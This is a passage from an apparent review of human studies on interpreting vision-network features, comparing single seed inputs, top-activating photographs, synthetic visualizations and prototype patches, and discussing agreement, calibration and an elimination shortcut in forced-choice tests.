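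Kappa can only be calculated for a fixed set of answers, which free descriptions don't provide. Researchers usually compare free descriptions using a sentence encoder, a language model that turns texts with similar meanings into vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is 1 when they point the same way. Agreement on a feature is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of descriptions. If three people describe a feature and the three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the agreement is $(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5$.

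De Santis and colleagues and Colin and colleagues both measured agreement this way, but with different encoders. In the 72-person study, people's names for LCBM's concepts were more similar than their names for BotCL's, by up to 0.35. Similarity scores have no fixed meaning and may change with the encoder, so they are mainly useful for comparing conditions within a study.

Similarity of wording is also an imperfect measure of agreement. Suppose two people see nine pictures of Dalmatians, and one writes "dog" while the other writes "Dalmatian". Both descriptions are true of every picture, and the two people may have the same idea in mind but have chosen different levels of detail. The similarity between their descriptions will still be below 1, and a measure based on fixed labels would count them as a complete mismatch. Asking both people whether a Labrador would activate the feature would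 show whether they disagree.

Measured agreement can also be too high. An encoder may well place "dogs facing left" and "dogs facing right" close together because they share most of their words, even though they describe different features. Two people might also both write "no pattern", and if those answers stay in the calculation, they count as perfect agreement even though neither person found the concept.

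### Checking confidence

A calibration curve shows whether confident answers are more often right. A researcher groups the answers by how sure people said they were, then plots the share of correct answers in each group against the stated confidence. If people are right on 90% of the answers they gave with 90% confidence, the point for that group lies on the diagonal. If they are right on only 70%, the point falls below the diagonal, which means they were overconfident.

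Studies of features mostly ask people to rate their confidence on a scale, and a 3 out of 3 isn't a probability. Researchers can check whether accuracy rises with the rating, but they can't tell from the ratings alone whether people are overconfident. Free descriptions add another problem because they are not simply right or wrong. Colin and colleagues instead interpret confidence alongside their other scores. Low confidence together with low agreement suggests an ambiguous feature, whereas high confidence in descriptions that fit the images badly suggests that people have misread the feature.

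Higher average confidence does not always mean higher accuracy. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues had 24 people predict how a classifier would judge beer reviews. Without an explanation of the classifier's reasoning, people were right 80.8% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.52 out of 5 on average. With explanations from each of four methods, accuracy was higher (83.3% to 98.3%) but average confidence was lower (4.13 to 4.45).

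That pattern didn't hold for news articles, where the most helpful explanations raised both accuracy and confidence. The participants were also predicting a model's final output rather than a feature's activation, and they always made their unaided judgment first. Still, the beer result suggests a risk for anyone who looks at a single seed input, because a simple display can feel easy to understand when it contains little that might contradict the first guess. The averages can't show whether people were badly calibrated within each condition, since their more confident answers may still have been right more often than their hesitant ones.

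### Right answers without the concept

A participant can answer a forced-choice question correctly without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common. The wrong query image comes from the bottom of the feature's ranking, and so do the nine weakly activating reference images. If those nine have something in common, the wrong query image may share it. In an example that Colin and colleagues reproduce, the weakly activating images make it clear that the feature doesn't detect corn, so a participant can rule out the query image that shows corn and choose the other one.

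Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment to find out how much this matters. They took features from ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, two image classifiers with different designs that Zimmermann and colleagues had studied. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each feature's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These images give little or no information about what the feature responds to. If the task measured only whether people understood the feature, participants should have scored about 50%.

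Participants scored above the 50% expected by chance with both models. For ResNet-50, 62 people completed 2,480 trials and got 60.0% right (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 people completed 1,840 trials and got 53.6% right (51.3% to 55.9%). These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the binomial test used to calculate them treats all trials as independent, but each person completed 40. This matters little for the ResNet-50 result, which is ten points above chance, but it makes the ViT-B/32 result less certain.

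The different baselines affect the comparison between the models. In the original study, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. Subtraction doesn't adjust for the fact that a higher baseline leaves less room to improve, but the rescaling used for kappa does.

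| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the strongest images | 83% | 80% |
| Score with mid-ranked images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 0.575 | 0.569 |

The two models are practically tied on the last measure, so the control experiment gives good reason to doubt the original ranking but little evidence for the reverse. The original ranking was already uncertain, because Zimmermann and colleagues found that most of the differences between their models were not statistically significant.

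Elimination is the most likely explanation for the scores above 50%, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because images in the middle of the ranking might still contain faint traces of the concept. Leaving the places of the strongest images empty would rule this out. Borowski and colleagues included trials with no reference images at all, but those trials measure how well people can guess from the two query images alone.

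Knowing what fails to activate a feature tells viewers something about it, but elimination is still a shortcut because the images at the very bottom of the ranking are rarely near misses. Learning that a feature doesn't respond to corn, for example, rules out an idea that few viewers would have had.

The shortcut would also distort a comparison between seeds and top activations. If one group saw a seed, another saw nine top images, and both saw the weakly activating images, people in either group could answer some questions by elimination. This would shrink the measured difference between the displays. Such a study should leave out the weakly activating images or measure a separate baseline for each display.

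### Agreement, fit and prediction

A high score may mean that people agree with each other, that the name they chose fits the examples they saw, or that the name predicts activations on new inputs. The first two can be true without the third, as with the invented feature that has an activation of 9 on Dalmatians, 7 on other dogs and 0 on everything else. People who see its top nine images will mostly agree on "Dalmatians", and the name fits all nine, but it wrongly predicts no response to a Labrador.

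Agreement scores compare descriptions only with each other, so they can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. To measure how well a description fits the images, Colin and colleagues compute a plausibility score. They cut out the most active part of each of the nine top images, use CLIP to turn these crops and the participant's description into vectors, and average the description's cosine similarity to the nine crops. The scores range from about 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from a different feature average 0.19. Since participants have already seen the nine images, the score can't show that "Dalmatians" is too narrow.

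The same nine images would be new to people who had seen only a seed, so for them the plausibility score would test prediction. Using the score to compare the two displays would favor the top-activation group, which would have already seen the images. Both groups should instead make predictions about images that neither has seen.

Even a prediction test can miss the error if the new images come only from the extremes. Suppose a test follows the design of Chiaburu and colleagues, with five top images and five random ones from a large collection in which dogs are rare. The top five are Dalmatians, and the random five probably include no dogs. In that case, predictions based on "Dalmatians" and on "dogs" would both have a correlation of 1 with the true activations. On the earlier collection of 40 animal pictures, which includes ten dogs of other kinds, the correlation would be only 0.71 for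 "Dalmatians" and 0.98 for "dogs".

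## What a seed input alone tells people

A person who has seen only a feature's seed knows one input that activates the feature and has to predict which others will. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from prototype networks such as ProtoPNet. For several years, their designers showed users a single training patch for each prototype.

In an example from Ma and colleagues, ProtoPNet correctly classified a picture of a male ruby-throated hummingbird. One of the prototypes it used was a patch that included a red throat. Because the seed defines a prototype, a viewer can be sure that the feature responds strongly to this patch. That rules out any concept the patch doesn't contain, such as webbed feet, but still leaves many possibilities.

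| Question | Concepts that fit the patch | A picture that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which object? | The bird, or the background next to it | The same background without a bird |
| Which part? | The throat, the head, the breast, or the border between throat and breast | A bird with its throat hidden |
| Which attribute? | Colour, feather texture, the shape of the coloured area, or the contrast of dark and light | A female of the species, which has no red throat |
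| How general? | Ruby-throated hummingbirds, all birds, or anything at all | A different bird with a red throat, or a red flower |

Even if the feature responds to something about the bird, there are 48 combinations of four parts, four attributes and three levels of generality. Some make little sense, but "red throat" is only one of those that do. A single example also does little to separate narrow concepts from broad ones, as the size principle predicts.

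The obvious name for a prototype may also be wrong. Ma and colleagues trained a modified network, ProtoPNet-Concepts, which displays several patches for each prototype. For the same hummingbird, the patches seemed to share a grey head and a change of colour between head and body, with either red or grey on the throat. Someone who had seen only a red-throated patch would probably have named the prototype after that colour. This doesn't show that ProtoPNet's own prototype had the broader meaning, because the two networks learned their prototypes separately.

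Some patches have no obvious name. Ma and colleagues could make out little except dark feathers in ProtoPNet's patches of all-black birds. When the network matched a patch to the leg of a least tern, they couldn't tell whether it was comparing wings or feet, because the feet in the patch were too small to see.

### One patch against several

Ma and colleagues also tested whether showing several patches per prototype helped people. They picked ten test pictures at random and took the network's two most probable classes for each. Participants saw the prototypes that supported each class and tried to choose the class that the network had predicted. One group saw explanations from ProtoPNet, with one patch per prototype, and the other saw explanations from ProtoPNet-Concepts, with several.

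People who saw one patch chose correctly 51.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.29). People who saw several patches chose correctly 62.1% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw one (p = 0.003). The difference is about one more correct answer out of ten per person. Ma and colleagues report 50 responses but don't make clear whether this was the total. Their p-values are consistent with about 49 people in each group.

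The study comes close to comparing a seed with a set of top activations, because every patch in a ProtoPNet-Concepts set gives its prototype the highest possible score. However, the networks differed in their training as well as in what people were shown. ProtoPNet-Concepts trains its prototypes to gather several similar patches around them, which may make the prototypes themselves easier to understand. A cleaner experiment would show one group a single patch from each ProtoPNet-Concepts prototype and another group the full set.

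Participants also had to predict a decision that depended on many prototypes together. A person could choose the right class without being able to name any of the features, or understand several of them and still choose the wrong class. The result is fairly good evidence that people found the second network's explanations more useful, but only indirect evidence that the concept is hard to identify from a single patch.

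### Whether people see the same resemblance

If a seed makes a feature clear, people should be able to compare the seed with a new picture and judge how strongly the picture will activate the feature. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the new picture that the network had matched to it.

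For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's similarity scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another, neither statistically significant. The p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 suggest that each correlation used about ten data points, which are too few to tell whether the ratings and scores were unrelated, so the ProtoTree result is more informative.

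Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked crowd workers two questions that are easy to confuse. The first was whether the marked region of a prototype was a good patch, meaning that it contained only identifying parts of the subject. The second was whether the marked regions in a prototype and in a new picture showed similar concepts. Workers saw two options at a time and could choose either, both or neither. The prototypes came from six kinds of network, which the researchers had trained on pictures of birds, cars, and members of the cat and dog families.

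| Network | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

Workers accepted nine in ten of ProtoTree's patches but saw a similar concept in only about a third of its matches. A patch can evidently look clear by itself without helping people recognise what else activates the feature. The size of the gap means little, though, because the two questions set different standards. The second set of instructions also told workers to select the closer pair, which may have discouraged them from answering "both".

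A baseline from the same experiment suggests that the low similarity figures are not unique to prototype networks. Davoodi and colleagues also tested ACE, which cuts pictures into pieces and groups the pieces by a network's internal vectors. Workers judged two pieces from the same group to be similar only 30.6% of the time. Either the workers were strict, or networks often group things by properties that people don't notice.

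*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of such mismatches. One ProtoPNet prototype for the rusty blackbird showed the bird's neck, but in the test pictures closest to it, the strongest response varied between the eyes, the beak and the neck. A prototype for snowmobiles showed skis, and most people who saw only that seed would presumably have written "skis", but the network matched it to wheels, tracks and whole vehicles.

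They also ran a study with 15 people, using ten everyday classes from ImageNet so that nobody needed to know bird species. When people saw the prototypes for a class, they picked the right class 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, compared with 10% by guessing. Many of ProtoTree's prototypes come from other classes, which probably explains its lower score. But people rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as "totally useful" for identifying the class.

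We can therefore learn little about individual features from the 98%. A person can recognise a snowmobile from several patches of it without knowing why the network needs each one. The usefulness ratings measure more directly what one seed conveys, though a patch can help people recognise a class and still leave the feature's concept unclear.

### Splitting prototypes that mix two concepts

Some later networks show more than one patch. PIP-Net illustrates each prototype with the ten patches that activate it most, and these sometimes show two different things, such as heads and wings. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) developed a way for users to split such prototypes and tested it on 54 people. Eighteen worked with pictures of birds, 18 with cars and 18 with pets.

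An algorithm first selected the ten prototypes in each collection whose patches fell into the most dissimilar groups. Participants decided whether each prototype was inconsistent and, if so, labelled its patches "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else". The method then copied each inconsistent prototype and its final-layer weights, and trained one version to respond to A and the other to B while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Participants then compared the two new sets of patches with the original.

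| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Splits judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on patch labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |

Michalski and colleagues suggest that some of the pet prototypes contained more than two concepts, which would make it hard to sort their patches into A and B. The figures in the first row don't show how common inconsistent prototypes are, because the algorithm had picked out the worst ones. The figures in the second row may be somewhat too favorable, because people were judging the results of their own edits and there was no comparison group.

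Some evidence also doesn't depend on users' opinions. The bird pictures have labels for body parts, so Michalski and colleagues could calculate the share of a prototype's patches that showed its most common part. When the algorithm split the ten selected prototypes by itself, this share rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and the network's accuracy stayed the same. But on a separate collection of synthetic birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

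Nobody in this study was shown only one patch, but the result is easy to predict. Suppose that six of a prototype's ten patches show heads and four show wings. People given a head as the seed would write "head", and people given a wing would agree just as readily on "wing". Neither group would have a reason to doubt its answer, because people can't tell from one patch that other patches show something different.

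### Heatmaps on a seed

A heatmap can help with the first two rows of the hummingbird table, the object and the part. It can also correct a misleading outline. ProtoPNet usually marks a prototype with a rectangle, and Davoodi and colleagues found cases where the feature was active only in the background but the rectangle also enclosed part of the subject, so a viewer would assume that the subject mattered. In their own experiments, Davoodi and colleagues drew a boundary around the area where the heatmap's values exceeded 70%.

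A seed input alone doesn't show which of its attributes the feature responds to, or at what level of generality. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives the example of a picture of an iguana that activates several classes in InceptionV1. A heatmap for each class marks the important regions, but it doesn't show what the network detects there.

Heatmaps can also make it hard to tell how strong a response is. If software scales the colours to each picture's own highest and lowest values, a weak response looks as bright as a strong one. *Feature Accentuation* proposes a common scale for many pictures. The user picks two percentiles of all the heatmap values in the collection, and the display hides regions below the lower one and fully reveals regions above the higher one. A common scale matters most for discovery seeds, whose activations may be far below the feature's maximum.

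Different methods can highlight different places. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues examined ProtoPNet's prototypes with a method intended to produce more precise heatmaps. For one prototype of the red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, the patch showed the back of the head but the new heatmap highlighted the beak. A viewer who saw both would have more information but be less sure how to describe the prototype.

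In one study, Kim and colleagues showed 50 participants a picture of a bird with four heatmaps, one for each of four possible classes, and asked them to choose the correct class. Participants were right 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The heatmaps were for whole classes, so we can't tell from this result whether a heatmap helps someone name a feature from its seed. Testing that would require showing the same seeds to two groups, one with heatmaps and one without.

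### Altering the seed to raise the activation

Another way to find out what matters in a seed is to change the picture so that the feature responds more strongly. Feature accentuation starts with the seed $x_0$ and adjusts it in many small steps, each chosen to increase the activation $a(x)$. Without any restriction, this tends to cover the picture in hallucinated patterns. The method therefore maximises

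$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|g(\tau(x)) - g(\tau(x_0))\|,$$

where $g$ is the vector of activations in an early layer of the network. The second term penalises changes that make the network process the altered picture differently from the seed. If $\lambda$ is too small, the picture drifts away from the seed, and if it is too large, the picture hardly changes. The symbol $\tau$ stands for a random crop with some added noise. Each step averages over 16 of these, and applies the same ones to both pictures.

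A viewer can then compare the picture before and after. A deeper red on the hummingbird's throat would suggest that the feature responds to colour, while a sharper border between the head and breast would suggest that it responds to contrast. A heatmap can't show which attribute the feature responds to.

The method can also add things that weren't in the original picture. When the researchers raised the activation for "school bus" in the iguana picture, bus-like details appeared, even though "school bus" was among the classes the iguana suppressed most. They therefore use a heatmap to hide changes in regions where the original picture didn't activate the feature.

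The method also leaves a picture unchanged if it already activates the feature as strongly as possible. Prototype seeds do, so the method is a poor fit for prototypes and better suited to discovery seeds.

*Feature Accentuation* reports a test on 298 people, using 50 neurons from InceptionV1. For each neuron, the researchers chose a seed that activated it strongly but was, by the network's own measure, as different as possible from the neuron's top image. Participants then decided which of two new images activated the neuron more. One activated it strongly and the other not at all, but both were about equally similar to the seed by the same measure.

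People with no explanation were right 50.3% of the time. Those who saw the neuron's single top image were right 55.9% of the time, and those who saw the altered seed 58.4%. The advantage of altered seeds over the top image was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but it was only 2.5 points. The design also favoured the altered seeds, since the researchers had chosen seeds that the top image would explain badly.

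The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether people in the no-explanation group saw the original seed. If they did, their score suggests that the seed alone was useless for this task, which would make sense because both answers resembled it equally. If they didn't, the experiment can't separate the benefit of altering the seed from the benefit of seeing it. Either way, 58.4% is not far above guessing, so most of these neurons probably remained unclear to most people.

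### When a seed is useful

The best reason to show a seed is that it connects the feature to the case someone wants to understand. *Feature Accentuation* includes a picture of a barber shop that a network classified as a truck. Someone investigating this mistake needs to know what in the barber shop resembled a truck, and a grid of trucks may not show that. The paper's altered version of the picture suggests that the network mistook the folds of a curtain for the side of a truck. This is the researchers' interpretation, and they didn't test whether other people would reach it.

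A seed is also a real input that activates the feature, so a defining seed is a useful check on names that come from elsewhere. It is much less useful as the source of a name, because it can't rule out a description that is too broad or one based on the wrong attribute.

In another experiment by Davoodi and colleagues, participants saw a new picture with its ten most active prototypes and predicted ProtoPNet's decision correctly 96% of the time. But each prototype came with a class number and a percentage for the strength of the match, so participants could simply add up the evidence for each class. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants had only the visual explanations, and those who saw ProtoPNet's did no better than chance. Their task was also harder, because they had to choose between the network's two most probable classes. Still, the contrast suggests that people in the first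 study relied largely on the numbers rather than on the prototypes themselves.

The main danger of a seed is that it can lead people to agree on the wrong name. If people name the object they see, as they tend to when they learn words, a group that sees the snowmobile's skis will agree on "skis", even though the network also matches that prototype to wheels and tracks. None of these prototype studies asked people to name the concept behind a single patch, so nobody has measured how often people would agree on a wrong name.

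## What the strongest activations tell people

Researchers have tested people's understanding of top activations more directly than their understanding of seeds. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, by Borowski and colleagues, compared photographs with synthetic images and also varied how many images people saw. The features came from InceptionV1, the image classifier that contains the neuron for cat faces and car fronts.

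Each feature was a channel, a quantity that the network computes at every position in a picture. The researchers averaged its values over all positions instead of taking the largest. An average favours properties that fill a picture, such as stripes, over small details, such as an eye, which raise the value at only a few positions. They then ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by this average and used those at the two ends of the ranking.

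Software makes a synthetic image by starting with random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise a feature's activation. The results tend to look noisy, so the method Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017 adds rules that make them look more natural. Many researchers expected such images to isolate exactly what a feature responds to, because a photograph always contains other things.

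### Photographs and synthetic images

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with this type of network, and 45 features. Participants did the forced-choice task with nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. The reference images were photographs in some blocks of trials and synthetic in others, but the query images were always photographs.

People chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. When they were right, they answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic images, and more often chose the highest of the three confidence ratings. This comparison leaves out wrong answers, so we can't tell from it whether people were also more confident in their mistakes.

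Photographs have an advantage in this test because they look more like the photographs that people have to judge. On their web page about the study, the researchers explain that the task comes down to which query image is more similar to the strongly activating ones. They argue that the test is fair because synthetic images are meant to explain how a feature responds to natural pictures. That is a good argument if the goal is prediction. But a person can match one photograph to nine others without being able to name what they share, so the 92% result is weak evidence of how well people would have labelled these features.

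The synthetic images also activated the features about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the software once a synthetic image reached the activation of a typical top photograph. These images had little contrast and showed almost nothing recognisable. A higher activation evidently doesn't make an image more informative to a person, even though the image is closer to what the feature responds to most.

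Before the main trials, participants rated how intuitively a set of synthetic images explained a set of photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was close to neutral, but individual ratings varied widely. Some participants found the synthetic images exhausting to look at, and four reported that their gut feeling about them was more reliable than further thought.

Researchers often publish examples of features that they picked because they look clear, so nine of the 45 features were hand-picked in this way. People did slightly better on these, but the difference was statistically significant only when results for photographs and synthetic images were analysed together (p = 0.035). Picking clear examples probably makes features look a little easier to understand than they are, at least in this network.

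### One image or nine

The second experiment had 23 participants and tested four displays. People saw either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. Borowski and colleagues report these figures for the smallest and largest displays:

| Display | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One strong image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong and nine weak images | 91% | 72% |

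(The abstract gives 65% instead of 64%.) Each person answered 20 questions for every combination of display and image type, so each figure comes from 460 answers. Everyone saw all four displays, but with a different set of 20 features for each, so they couldn't use what they had learned about a feature from nine images when they later saw only one. Lewis and Frank's work on word learning had pointed to this carry-over problem.

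With photographs, accuracy rose by 18 points between the two displays. This increase combines the effects of adding eight strong images and nine weak ones. The researchers also tested the two displays in between, nine strong images alone and one strong image with one weak image, but they show these results only as bars in a chart, so the 18 points can't be divided precisely between the two effects. They conclude that more images and weakly activating images both tend to help, and that both help more with photographs.

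The result for nine strong and nine weak photographs was almost the same in both experiments, at 92% and 91%. For synthetic images, it fell from 82% to 72%. The second experiment used mostly different features. It also included people with no background in the field, but they did about as well as the experts, so including them probably didn't cause the drop. The usefulness of synthetic images seems to depend more on the details of the test than that of photographs does.

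Under the size principle, nine examples should narrow down a concept better than one. But nine images can also raise the score of a viewer who never settles on a concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the strongest images for the cat-and-car neuron show cats and 40% show cars. A viewer who sees one of these images looks for the same kind of object in the two query images, and guesses if neither contains it. That image and the correct query image show the same kind of object 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and the viewer guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases, for a score of 76%.

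With nine reference images, cats and cars will almost always both appear, and the same viewer is right 99.8% of the time. The feature has no single concept to find, so the extra images help only by giving the viewer more things to match. We can't tell how much of the improvement in the real experiment came from people forming a better concept of the feature and how much came from better matching. Asking them to name the feature after each trial would have helped separate the two.

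The choice of query images may have made the advantage of nine images look slightly smaller than it was. In single-image trials, the strong query came from the 40 photographs that activated the feature most. In nine-image trials, because of a programming error, it came from those ranked 91st to 110th. People who saw nine images therefore had to recognise slightly weaker examples. But even the 110th photograph is in the top 0.3% of the 50,000, so the whole experiment tested people's knowledge of the extremes.

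Participants in the second experiment also rated their confidence in every answer, but the published confidence results combine all four displays. They confirm that people were more confident with photographs than with synthetic images. They don't show whether people were more confident after seeing nine images than after seeing one.

### A top image compared with a seed

A viewer who has only one photograph is in much the same position as a viewer who has only a seed example, except that the researchers chose the photograph because it strongly activates the feature.

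If this experiment had included DINOv2 feature 9823 and people had seen one of its lamps, the correct query would very likely have been another lamp, and the first lamp would have helped them choose it. A photograph of Rio de Janeiro would have helped much less. The 73% is therefore probably too high for discovery seeds, which may activate their features only weakly.

A defining seed is more comparable to a photograph that strongly activates the feature, since the seed is at or near the feature's highest activation. People who see such a seed might do about as well as people who see one such photograph. But the experiment used ordinary channels in InceptionV1, and training a prototype network may produce features that are easier or harder to recognise from one example.

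In *Feature Accentuation*, people who saw a single top image were right only 55.9% of the time, probably because both queries were about equally similar to a seed that didn't resemble the top image. Borowski and colleagues instead took one query from near the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom. A single top image is a fairly good guide to similar pictures, but not to the other kinds of picture that activate the feature.

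### Experts and difficult features

Ten of the 23 people in the second experiment had worked with this type of network or knew it well. These experts did no better overall than the other 13 (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The result is still plausible because the task requires no knowledge of networks. The researchers just told the non-experts to find the picture that would be a computer program's favourite.

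This is reassuring for studies that recruit people online, but it may not extend to other tasks. Experts know that a feature can respond to several unrelated things and that the top images come from a ranking. That knowledge helps little when choosing between two pictures, but it could matter more when deciding whether a label such as "Dalmatians" is too narrow, which this experiment didn't test.

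Accuracy varied much more between features than between the two groups of people. Borowski and colleagues compared the features in the first experiment, where ten people judged each one. For some features, all ten were right with both photographs and synthetic images. These features seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes, and the images that activated them strongly often differed obviously from those that activated them weakly, such as dogs against humans or round shapes against angular ones.

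Features were difficult when their reference images varied widely, when they responded to something very small, or when the researchers recognised no property that the images shared. Others gave conflicting clues. In one trial, the correct query was a photograph of a frog, but both the strongly and the weakly activating synthetic images fit a frog. The strongly activating ones contained eyes and earthy colours, and the weakly activating ones contained eyes and shapes like limbs. A viewer would have had to know whether colour or shape mattered more.

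How difficult a feature was also depended on the type of image people saw. For one of the two hardest features, only four of the ten people were right with synthetic images, but nine were right with photographs. For the other, the numbers were reversed. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, since the researchers picked out the most extreme scores and each score came from only ten answers. But the difference is still a reason not to call a feature uninterpretable just because people failed to understand one set of images.

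### Which part of the picture matters

People can often choose the right photograph without knowing what in it activates the feature. If all nine reference images show dogs on grass, a person will pick the new picture of a dog on grass whether the feature responds to the dog's ears, its fur or the grass. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) presents a test in which this kind of matching doesn't help.

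In one experiment, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a feature of InceptionV1. Each copy had a plain-coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, it was where the activation remained highest. Participants looked at nine reference images that strongly activated the feature and tried to choose the copy that still activated it more. Because the copies differed only in their squares, participants had to work out which part of the photograph mattered.

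The researchers recruited 250 people online and divided them into five groups of 50. Each group saw a different kind of reference image or none at all, and each person answered 18 questions. The researchers also calculated how often simple rules would have given the right answer without any reference images.

| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
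| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the region with less contrast | 63% |

People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They could presumably work out that covering a patch of blue sky usually matters less than covering an animal's head. Each of the four kinds of reference image raised accuracy by only six or seven points (the abstract gives 68% for synthetic images). These gains were statistically significant, but the differences between the four kinds were not.

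These results are evidence against the idea that synthetic images give people a more precise understanding of a feature than photographs do. Showing people both kinds of image together did not help either, although researchers often combine them in the hope that each will make up for the other's weaknesses.

The blurred photographs provide some evidence about whether heatmaps help. Each photograph was blurred except for one patch, where covering the picture would have reduced the activation most. Like a heatmap, the sharp patch should have shown people where to look, but people who saw these photographs did no better than people who saw unblurred ones. Perhaps nine examples already make the important part fairly obvious, or perhaps blurring removes surroundings that help people recognise it. A heatmap might be more useful on a single seed, because people have no other pictures to compare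 it with.

Low effort is unlikely to explain the small gains. Participants had to pass several checks, including practice questions and questions with obvious answers. The two lead researchers, who had designed the experiment, also answered every question with every kind of reference image and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some mistakes involved choices that made little difference to the feature. A square of fixed size is also crude, because it may cover only part of the important region. But scores varied widely between features. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, scored at or just above 50% on most, and scored clearly below 50% on one. People who are guessing should score about 50%, so a lower score suggests that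 many shared the same wrong idea.

Zimmermann and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa to measure how often people made the same choices. Agreement was above chance but never exceeded 0.40. People who saw unaltered photographs, alone or with synthetic images, agreed with each other somewhat more than the other groups did, including people who saw only synthetic images. But the synthetic-only group was about as accurate as those who saw photographs, so greater agreement didn't come with better understanding.

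People may have agreed partly because the same things caught their eye, regardless of what the features responded to. The researchers used a model of human eye movements to predict which parts of each picture would attract attention, and tested a rule that kept the more eye-catching region visible. Of all the simple rules, this one matched people's choices best.

The two studies addressed different questions, so their scores can't be compared directly. But together they suggest that top activations help people recognise other pictures that strongly activate a feature much more than they help people find the part of a picture that activates it. Someone writing a label usually needs to do both. If all the top images show dogs on grass, the person has to find the part that activates the feature to know whether to write "dog" or "grass".

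### Results that elimination weakens

In the study by Borowski and colleagues, everyone who saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images could use the shortcut that Colin and colleagues measured, which is to rule out the query that resembles the weakly activating images. Some participants described using it. Three said that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions. The researchers also told participants the right answer after every trial, which would have helped them discover the shortcut.

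Elimination probably doesn't account for much of the 91%, however. Suppose that it works as well for InceptionV1 as it did for ResNet-50, where people scored 60% without useful strong images. That score would result if the weak images settled 20% of the questions and people guessed on the rest. If the strong images settle a share $s$ of the questions independently, people are wrong on half of those that neither set settles:

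$$1 - 0.91 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)(1-0.20).$$

This gives $s = 0.775$, so people who saw only the strong images would score about 89%. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because nobody has measured the baseline for InceptionV1 and the two sources of information may overlap. But elimination would have to be far more effective than it was for ResNet-50 to explain most of the result.

People may have ruled out pictures that resembled the weakly activating references, which could explain part of the gap between photographs and synthetic images. When the strongly activating references were synthetic, the weakly activating ones were too, and it's harder to rule out a photograph by its resemblance to a strange synthetic pattern than by its resemblance to another photograph. Photographs still led by 73% to 64% in the display with one strong image and no weak ones, where elimination was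 impossible. Their advantage for recognising strongly activating pictures is therefore real, though the 19-point gap in the largest display may exaggerate it.

The occlusion study doesn't have this problem, because participants saw no weakly activating images. They could still guess which parts of a picture matter, which is reflected in the 60% they scored without reference images. The researchers measured that baseline with the same pictures as the main results, so the gain of six or seven points is easier to trust than the larger gains in the earlier study.

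Elimination matters most for Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's (2023) comparison of nine vision models. They concluded that larger models and larger training sets had not made features easier to interpret, and that none of the newer models did better than InceptionV1. The control experiment has already cast doubt on the order of two of these models.

To find out whether scale helps, someone would have to measure the baseline for the other seven models or repeat the comparison without the weakly activating images. Automated tests would make this easier because they need no participants. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an automated measure that closely matches human judgments. But if people made those judgments partly by elimination, a measure that reproduces them will probably have the same flaw.

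### Neurons and dictionary features

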